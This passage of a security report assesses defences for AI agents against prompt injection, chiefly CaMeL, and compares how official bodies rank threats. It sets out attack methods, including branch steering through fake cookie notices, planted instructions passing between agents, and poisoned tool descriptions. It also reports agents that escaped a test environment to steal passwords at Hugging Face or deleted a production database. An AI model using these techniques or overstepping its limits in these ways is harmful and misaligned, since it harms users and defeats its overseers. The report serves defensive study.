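Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Combining tasks and goals gives several hundred attack cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in earlier AgentDojo tests, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness.

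Later tests by other groups confirm the security but put the cost higher.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 completed |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking tasks | Not compared here | Turning on the rules halved the completion rate |
| *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, industrial tasks, no rules | Not tested | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed, on average |

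In the first test, *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with a competing defence, also called SecureClaw, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. The researchers ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, and CaMeL may have failed some tasks because the adapter fitted it poorly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found the halving on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without rules, CaMeL fixes the agent's steps but does not check the data that passes through them, so tests without rules understate how much full protection reduces task completion.

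Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the third test on groups of agents, using five models. One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, while an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. CaMeL performed reasonably only after the researchers added detailed descriptions of every tool's output. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points on average, which suggests that better planners cope better with the restrictions.

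Newer models may also gain less security from CaMeL on this kind of test. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark. CaMeL's main advantage over a model with a low attack success rate is that its limits on the agent's steps do not depend on which attacks the testers tried.

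### What CaMeL would do in the earlier cases

The design suggests what would have happened if agents in earlier cases had used CaMeL. The table gives inferences, not test results.

| Case | Likely plan | Would CaMeL stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | Fetch the page, summarise it, show the summary | Yes, because no step opens an account or posts a reply |
| EchoLeak | Search mail and files, write an answer, display it | Only if a rule also covers images and links in the displayed answer |
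| False DeBank site | Search for the address and show it | No, because the false address fits the plan |
| postmark-mcp | Write an email and send it | No, because the tool copies the email after the interpreter has approved it |
| Hugging Face | Complete the security test | Not by separating the two models, since no outsider had planted the aim |

### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

An agent cannot fully plan some tasks until it has read something. If a user asks it to follow the steps in a colleague's email, the planning model has to read the email to learn the steps, which exposes it to anything else the email contains. Coding agents have the same problem when their next step depends on an error message.

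Operating a graphical interface also seems to require constant reading, because an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out in advance what to do in many possible situations, such as when a cookie notice appears. The quarantined model then looked at the screen and reported which situation applied. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo plans.

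With this method, agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent, perhaps because the detailed plans helped. The method makes planning possible for more tasks, but it does not solve the problem of the colleague's email, where the plan has to come from an outsider's text.

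Other researchers keep the ordinary agent loop and compare each action with the user's request. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), a separate model that sees only the request lists the actions it expects. Software blocks any tool that is not on the list, and a model checks calls that use an expected tool in an unexpected way. On 1,054 attack cases, the attack success rate fell from 72.8 per cent to zero, with false alarms in 1.49 per cent of harmless cases. But the model that checks these calls also reads the agent's reasoning, which the agent may have written after reading hostile text, so an attacker could try to influence the check through that reasoning.

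In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a checker that receives proposed actions and a short history but no raw outside text. When it rejects an action, it explains why and lets the agent try once more. They report that attacks succeeded 0.65 per cent of the time and that usefulness fell by an average of 1.45 per cent, far less than with CaMeL. But they tested only hand-written attacks, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that adaptive attacks could succeed much more often. The checker is also a language model, so its approval doesn't guarantee that an action is safe.

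### False facts that steer a correct plan

A plan with branches lets an attacker influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing any cookie notice, so when the quarantined model detects the fake one, the agent clicks through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

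CaMeL's rules are of little use here. A rule can restrict an email tool because sending an email always has roughly the same effect, but a click may close a notice, delete a file or make a payment. Foerster and colleagues tried two other checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's source code, and the other used a second model to check the first model's reading of the screenshot. They also designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in each, so they describe these defences as probabilistic.

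The false DeBank site is a simpler example of the problem. CaMeL's labels could record that the address came from a search result, but not whether it was correct.

### Weak rules and leaks in the tracking

How well CaMeL protects data depends on its rules. A rule that lets an agent email anyone in the company would not stop planted text from redirecting confidential notes to the wrong employee. Someone has to write a suitable rule for each tool and update it when people's jobs change. Rules that are too strict will block ordinary work.

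The interpreter can also fail to label secret information as secret. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program first marks a customer as rich, then checks the customer's bank balance and removes the mark if the balance is low. The interpreter labels the mark as secret only if the program changes it. When the balance is high, the mark stays public, and a later step can send an email because of it. The recipient then knows that the balance is high, although the email contains no private data. Planted text cannot reach the planning model, so this leak would occur only if the planning model wrote such a program on its own.

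A second leak comes from the way CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether the interpreter blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one fact about it. The retries happen outside the tracked program, and enough of them could reveal the whole secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies a related danger in refusals. An attacker who can see the contents of a refused request may learn private data, but seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless, so developers should be careful about what they put in error messages.

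Several groups are trying to make the tracking more rigorous. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used a computer to check a proof of its security. An agent built with it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did when run without rules. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the plan before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* also checks code in advance, which lets the agent use a full programming language instead of simplified Python. These methods can show that software enforces a rule correctly, but not that the rule is the right one.

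### Hostile tools and messages from other agents

CaMeL trusts its tools in two ways. The interpreter relies on each tool to work as described, which the postmark-mcp package did not. The planning model also reads tool descriptions as trusted text, so a poisoned description, like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, could reach the model that CaMeL shields from untrusted text. Signing and registry checks can keep out some hostile tools, but CaMeL does not check tools itself.

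An agent can also use another agent as a tool, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this breaks CaMeL's protection. They set up three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

The planning models of the first two agents never received the planted text. But the coordinating agent's program included the summary, which contained that text, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planning model received the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

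The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instructions, so it never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. In their AgentDojo test with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately and never with multi-CaMeL. All the successful attacks on separate CaMeL agents relied on untrusted data becoming another agent's instructions. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, which is a small loss if a group already uses CaMeL.

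### Harm that starts with the planning model

CaMeL assumes that the planning model will try to do what the user asked and needs protection only from outsiders. If the model's plan for completing a task includes breaking into a website, the interpreter will run that plan unless a rule forbids one of its steps.

A fixed plan might still prevent some self-initiated harm. An ordinary agent that reaches a login page can look for a way around it, while a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches already in its program until the planning model writes a new one. None of the studies described here reports a test of CaMeL on this kind of behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum notes that controls against attackers may also limit accidental harm. For example, restrictions on network access apply whatever an agent's reason for contacting a site, provided it cannot get around them.

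### The Rule of Two and other design patterns

A developer who does not want to build an interpreter can limit an agent's powers more simply. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses the example of an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. According to the wording in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

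- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

The email assistant has all three properties. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that Meta wants such an agent to work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions. A developer could also remove one of the properties by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders.

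The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta. Its third property covers making changes as well as sending data, so the rule applies to an agent that could delete a user's files. But the diagram that Conffab reproduces labels every combination of two properties "safe", which is too generous. A developer might have counted only two properties in Cline's issue-sorting agent and missed the shared cache that led to the publishing credentials.

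The rule restricts a whole session, whereas CaMeL restricts each piece of data. With CaMeL, an agent can read a stranger's email, search private files and send a message in one session, as long as CaMeL's policies allow each value to go where the program sends it. CaMeL is more flexible than the rule but much harder to build.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected a wider set of designs in 2025. In a summary quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, they write that the patterns deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks", which they consider a good trade-off. This trade-off suits a company that needs an agent for one job, such as answering questions about orders, better than a vendor whose browser agent is supposed to do whatever its user asks.

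### What vendors have deployed

Vendors mostly combine several partial defences. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief describes the following measures:

- training that tells a model which instructions take priority
- classifiers that look for attacks in the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity
- sandboxes and limits on files and network access
- a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's accounts
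- permission for a tool that lasts for one task only
- checks that stop an agent from automatically opening web addresses that are not publicly indexed
- directories of vetted tools

Checking web addresses against a public index would make it harder to steal data by putting it into a link, because an address made from a user's private data would not normally be in the index. Logged-out browsing would have prevented the theft from Gmail in the Comet attack. Both measures work even if the model follows planted instructions, but they also remove abilities that some users want. For example, an agent cannot manage a user's mail while logged out of her account.

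Anthropic's Chrome extension relies more on judgement, because its classifier checks actions much as AgentVisor's checker does. This lets the agent change its plans as it reads, but the classifier can make mistakes. Confirmation prompts add another check, although the Forum warns that users who click through them may have only "the illusion of oversight".

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies' security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted limits, because a valid credential alone does not establish which actions the agent may take. These checks address the confused deputy problem, and CaMeL's rules are one way to implement them. Most companies could start with something simpler, such as a list of approved recipients for outgoing mail.

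### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the blogger mbgsec approvingly quotes Meta's description of prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and adds that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still maintain that developers can fix it. Opinion inside those companies is probably divided, since researchers from both helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*. The Frontier Model Forum takes a middle position, describing research on resisting injection as "still maturing" and advising developers not to rely on detection alone. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre is more pessimistic and thinks developers may never eliminate the problem.

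The best evidence for optimism is the fall in attack success rates, which reached zero in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5 with safeguards. But the defences Nasr's team broke had also looked nearly perfect at first. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can't show whether that optimism is justified. A convincing test would give skilled attackers time to study the newest model and its safeguards together.

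The two sides may also differ on whether a solution means a model that never obeys planted text or a system in which planted text cannot cause certain kinds of harm. Nobody has shown such a model, but CaMeL comes close to such a system for tasks that a model can plan in advance, provided that the tools can be trusted and the rules are good. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it for this reason after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress". For many products, the remaining obstacle is the loss of usefulness. A 13-point loss may be acceptable for an agent that handles a company's payments, but a vendor of a general browser agent would have to persuade users to accept more failed tasks in return for protection they may never notice.

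## Which threats matter most for deployed systems

CaMeL would have stopped the Comet attack but would not have stopped postmark-mcp from copying emails. No defence covers every case, so a company has to decide which threats to deal with first. The table gives one case of each kind of threat. "Observed with loss" means that someone outside a test lost data or control of a system. "Observed without proven loss" means that an attacker tried the method on the public but nobody has identified a victim. The last column is an inference from CaMeL's design.

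| Case | Adversary | Route to the agent | Privileges | Harm | Who could notice | Evidence | Would CaMeL limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection Arena | A contestant who controls one text | A review, email or code comment | Simulated tools | A harmful action hidden from the user | Someone reading the tool logs | Only demonstrated | Yes, for tasks it can plan in advance |
| Fake Python library | A fraudster with a website | Search results | A card or wallet | A $3 payment for nothing | The user; the payment processor | Observed without proven loss | Yes, if the plan has no payment step |
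| Comet | Anyone who can post a comment | The user asks for a summary | All logged-in accounts | Takeover of an account | The user | Only demonstrated | Yes |
| postmark-mcp | An impostor who controls the code | An update to an installed tool | Sending email | A stranger receives every email | Anyone checking the mail logs | Observed without proven loss | No |
| Cline | Someone who can open a bug report | Probably the report's title | A command line and a shared cache | An unauthorised release | Maintainers; package scanners | Observed with loss | Partly; it could block the installation but not repair the cache |
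| ServiceNow | A user with few rights | A ticket, then a second agent | An administrator's | Theft of records | The administrator | Only demonstrated | Only if agents exchange data and instructions separately |
| Hugging Face | None; the agents faced unsolved tasks | The agents left their test environment | A command line and exposed passwords | Theft of passwords, code and data | Hugging Face; OpenAI | Observed with loss | Not by separating the two models |

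Somebody probably lost data to postmark-mcp, although nobody has identified a victim. The Cline incident counts as a loss because an attacker used Cline's publishing credentials, but the damage was small.

The seven cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show which threat is most common. The evidence column also depends on how visible the harm is, so the threats with proven losses may be the ones that are easiest to see. Cline's false release was public, and Hugging Face had its own logs and people to read them. A $3 payment would appear on one person's card statement, and that person might not question it.

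### A simple measure of expected loss

A company can compare threats by estimating what each would cost on average:

expected loss = exposures × chance the agent obeys × chance its privileges permit the act × loss

Exposures are the hostile texts or tools that the company's agents encounter in a given period. The loss is the cost of one successful attack. All figures in the examples below are invented.

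Suppose a company's shopping agents read 10,000 hostile pages a month. They follow the malicious instructions on 0.5 per cent of those pages, their privileges allow the requested payment in 20 per cent of those cases, and each payment costs the company $5. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 × $5 = $50 a month, or $600 a year.

The company has also installed an email tool that has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning hostile. The tool's own code does the harm, so the factor for whether the agent obeys is 1. The tool's privileges have a 50 per cent chance of letting it reach data whose theft would cost $2 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 × $2,000,000 = $20,000 a year, about 33 times the loss from the pages. Ranking the two threats by number of attacks would reverse the order, because the agents read 120,000 hostile pages a year while the tool turns hostile once in fifty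 years on average.

Changing the privileges can reverse the ranking:

| Invented case | Exposures a year | Chance of obeying | Chance privileges permit it | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages, small payments | 120,000 | 0.5% | 20% | $5 | $600 |
| Hostile pages, agents can also reach a mailbox | 120,000 | 0.5% | 20% | $5,000 | $600,000 |
| Hostile tool with broad access | 0.02 | Not needed | 50% | $2 million | $20,000 |
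| Hostile tool kept away from most data | 0.02 | Not needed | 1% | $2 million | $400 |

If the model obeyed malicious instructions a tenth as often, the figures in the first two rows would fall by 90 per cent and those in the last two would not change. A buyer who compares only attack success rates would therefore miss the risk from the tool.

The formula's factors are hard to estimate. Researchers have measured how often agents obey, but the rate for a single model varies several-fold between tests. Nobody knows how many hostile pages agents read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measures that a company could compute from records of its own agents, including an unsafe action rate and the time taken to contain an attack. These would help estimate the later factors but not exposures.

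Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the shopping agents never obey hostile pages and cannot pay, while the other half obey 1 per cent of hostile pages and can pay in 40 per cent of cases. The averages are still 0.5 and 20 per cent, but the true expected loss is $100 a month, twice the earlier result. Attackers who look for agents that are both easy to fool and well funded would widen this gap.

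When an agent causes harm on its own initiative, the exposures are tasks it cannot finish by permitted means, and the chance that it oversteps its limits replaces the chance of obeying. The loss may also fall on someone else, as it did at Hugging Face and among Cline's users, so a company that counts only its own losses would spend too little to prevent such harm.

### Averages and rare large losses

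The tool's expected loss of $20,000 a year is an average over 99 years in which the company loses nothing to it and one in which it loses $2 million. The hostile pages cause about ten small payments every month, which the company can treat as a running cost. A firm with $1 million in reserves could pay for these fake purchases indefinitely, but one theft through the tool would bankrupt it. Such a firm should therefore care more about the tool than the 33-fold difference suggests.

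Insurance normally deals with losses like this, but only if they strike customers at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with the same risk from its email tool. If every company uses a different tool and the tools fail independently, the insurer can expect ten claims a year, worth $20 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If they all use the same tool, claims still average $20 million a year, but the insurer has none in 49 years out of 50 and about 500, worth $1 billion, in the other year.

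Agents can fail together because they run on the same model, use the same popular tool, or pass hostile instructions to one another. These correlated failures are much more serious if the agents have high privileges and if nobody discovers the failures for a long time.

| Condition | What has happened or worked in tests | What remains an extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model or shared weakness | Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model | One page hijacking a large share of agents in use |
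| Popular tool | Cline's false release had about 4,000 downloads in eight hours | Destructive malware reaching millions of users by the same route |
| Spreading instructions | AgentWorm spread between agents on an isolated network | An outbreak among agents in public use |
| High privileges | An attacker used Cline's publishing token; OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face | Agents doing similar damage to a bank or power company |
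| Late discovery | OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack with its own agents a week after it ended | Planted text lying dormant in many agents' memories for months |

The Hugging Face breach, which involved about 700 agents, came closest to combining these conditions, but the agents had no reason to destroy anything. No known incident has combined this many agents with an attacker who wanted to do as much damage as possible.

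Attacks through some routes are more likely to be discovered late. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's classification, a planted prompt typically lasts for one session, whereas poisoned memory stays in the store and an update channel can keep delivering a compromised component. An attack through memory or a tool therefore has more time to reach more agents before anyone reacts.

The fullest descriptions of a chain of failures are hypothetical. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) imagines a company whose security agents respond to attacks automatically. One agent mistakes normal traffic for an attack, the others accept its alert, and together they shut down the network. Cyber agencies in five countries describe a similar scenario, in which a small fault makes agents hand unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. The agents then accept one another's false outputs, and one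 picks a malicious tool. Each step in the scenario has happened separately or is plausible.

Using several models would reduce the danger of a shared weakness, although the Arena's results suggest that the strongest attacks would still work on many of them. The agencies also recommend introducing agents in stages, separating high-risk agents from the rest, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version. These measures limit how many agents fail before someone can react. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs as well, so that a hijacked agent can't erase the evidence.

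### What official bodies put first

Several organisations have published lists of threats to agents, and they disagree about which threats belong at the top. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with help from more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum published its brief in June 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), in May with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for advice but has not issued a ranking.

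| Source | What comes first | Place of harm without an attacker | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, agents | Hijacking of the agent's goal, then misuse of tools, then abuse of identity and privileges | "Rogue agents", tenth, which also covers compromised agents | Expert opinion and selected incidents |
| Frontier Model Forum | Agents acting outside their intended scope; access to private data is "equally concerning" | Part of the main concern | Discussions with security experts |
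| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Privileges | "Behaviour risks", third of five classes | The agencies' judgement, with invented scenarios |
| NIST | No ranking | One of three classes of risk | Public comments |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ranks threats in the most detail but gives little explanation for the order. It names incidents for six of its ten entries but none for abuse of privileges, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust, yet it describes the whole list as "not theoretical risks". Its example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated without any known victims. Its example of a rogue agent, the last entry, is a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database, causing a real loss. The ranking therefore does not follow the strength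 of the evidence.

The Forum's main concern is broader than OWASP's first entry. It covers any agent that takes serious actions outside its intended scope, whether because of an injection, a badly worded instruction or errors that build up over many steps. The brief then lists prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools without ranking them. Anthropic named the same three in its submission to NIST, but it belongs to the Forum, so the match is weak evidence of independent agreement.

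The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) gives a different order, recommending research and guidance first on tool access and privileges, then on how agents interact, and then on resisting injection. An organisation can regard injection as a serious threat and still think companies need advice on privileges more urgently.

The cyber agencies put privileges first because privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that agents can introduce. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can approve payments with the agent's authority, while the logs look normal. The agencies mention prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models.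 They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data, which would exclude many of the products described in earlier sections.

When NIST (2026) opened its inquiry in January, it named hijacking and backdoor attacks among the dangers to agents. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST RFI*, NIST also asked about insecure models and about harmful behaviour that occurs without malicious input. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that basic security practices still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the submissions, finds a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the greatest threat. That consensus covers only those who chose to respond, including technology companies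 and trade groups.

The respondents also differ over how new the problem is. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, told NIST that threats to agents differ in kind from threats to ordinary software. The cyber agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes. These views are partly compatible, because a new kind of attack can still do damage through an old fault, such as an account with too many permissions.

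### What incident counts can and cannot show

OWASP combined expert opinion with incident records in a separate list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which it updated in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of each score and incidents one-quarter. OWASP gave the votes more weight so that one unusual year of incidents would not outweigh practitioners' judgement. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, according to ReversingLabs, and software sorted them into categories.

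Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act, rose from sixth to third, with support from both votes and incidents. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh.

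OWASP attributes the low count for injection to successful defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti, a security vendor, goes further and calls the count "a measure of defensive spend, not of a shrinking risk". This explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if few criminals used the method, and the incident record can't show which is true. Records of blocked attacks would help. Public scans have so far found mostly crude attempts and pranks, which suggests that low use is at least part of the reason, though these scans miss subtle attacks.

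Vulnerability databases are also poorly suited to this question because they record flaws in products, so a person whose agent paid a fraudster may never appear in one. The totals also depend on how incidents are classified. EchoLeak could count as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, or improper handling of output, a category that now includes programs that load images automatically. The list covers all applications of language models, including chatbots, so its incident counts do not describe agents alone.

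Many losses probably go unreported. A hijacked agent can hide what it did, and a user who notices a strange payment may blame the shop. Companies may also prefer to say nothing. OpenAI reportedly waited weeks before making the German wiki incident public. So a lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety for agents than for a product whose failures are obvious.

Security vendors have the opposite incentive, because alarming figures help them sell protection. NeuralTrust claims that every risk on OWASP's list for agents "has a documented real-world incident behind it", but OWASP's announcement names incidents for only six. Koi's guess at the number of organisations affected by postmark-mcp and Ox Security's percentages of flagged servers can also make the danger look larger than the evidence shows.

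Other sources have interests too. AI developers benefit from low published attack success rates. The Forum, which represents them, calls agent security a responsibility that developers share with the companies and people who use agents. This is reasonable, but it also shifts some of the blame for failures away from the Forum's members. OWASP (2026) announced new industry sponsors alongside its latest list.

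Under-reporting lowers the number of known victims, while vendors can overestimate the number of hostile tools or possible victims. These errors affect different figures, so they do not cancel out. The most reliable figures come from studies that state what they counted and confirmed each case by hand. One such finding is that well under 1 per cent of skills across several marketplaces were malicious. Even these figures count hostile components, not victims' losses.

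### Injection, excess privileges or the agent itself

The rankings reflect three views of where the main danger lies. People who rank injection first can point out that almost anyone can attempt it, that contestants hijacked all 13 models in the Arena, and that nobody has found a complete fix. Most of the other attacks also start with injection. For example, an email assistant with more permissions than it needs may be harmless until it follows instructions in a stranger's message.

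Evidence of actual losses is much thinner. The best candidate is the Cline incident, where injection is likely but unproven. Attack success rates have also fallen with each recent generation of models. If they keep falling under adaptive attacks as well as in the developers' tests, injection will matter less, at least for agents built on the newest models.

A second view is that excess privileges and ordinary software flaws matter more. Five of the six faults in the Cline chain had nothing to do with the model. In Claude for Chrome, another extension could forge the user's click no matter which model was running. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study of 11 frameworks for building such applications, which found 19 flaws that could let an attacker run code. The Forum makes the same argument, giving the example of an injection that does little harm in a tightly restricted agent but can lead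 to data theft in one with stored passwords and broad access to files.

Much of the disagreement between these two views disappears in the expected-loss formula, which multiplies the chance that the agent obeys an injected instruction by the damage its privileges allow. Halving either factor halves the expected loss. A company that buys an agent cannot retrain the model, but it can quickly remove the agent's access to the payroll. For such a company, privileges are the better place to start, even if injection is the most likely way for an attack to begin.

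Reducing privileges has limits. The attack using the false DeBank site required an agent only to read pages and answer a question. Privileges can also grow after a company sets them, as they did through Cline's shared cache and the exposed passwords that OpenAI's agents found. A company will underestimate the risk if it calculates it using only the privileges it granted and not those the agent could obtain.

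The third view, that self-initiated harm is the main danger, has gained support since the Hugging Face breach, which caused the most serious documented loss of the seven cases. Seven months before the breach, OWASP had ranked rogue agents tenth. In one example from the cyber agencies, an agent told to keep a system running as long as possible switches off security updates to avoid restarts. The high number of misinformation incidents gives this view some indirect support, since an agent may act on its own wrong answer.

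The conditions at Hugging Face were unusual, however, and the agents in the Epoch AI incident had orders never to stop. Neither case shows how often such attacks occur when agents do everyday work, and OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that they are much rarer when agents run in the same set-up as its coding product.

The current evidence therefore supports different priorities for different deployments. For an assistant with no logins and no means of payment, false information is a larger concern than theft. For a browser agent with access to a mailbox, injection and faults in the software around the model come first, because any stranger can reach the agent and the loss has no fixed limit. For a company that connects its agents to dozens of outside tools, the main concern is a tool becoming malicious. For a laboratory that trains persistent agents and gives them hard tasks with a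 command line, self-initiated harm comes first, because it has already caused a serious loss in that setting.
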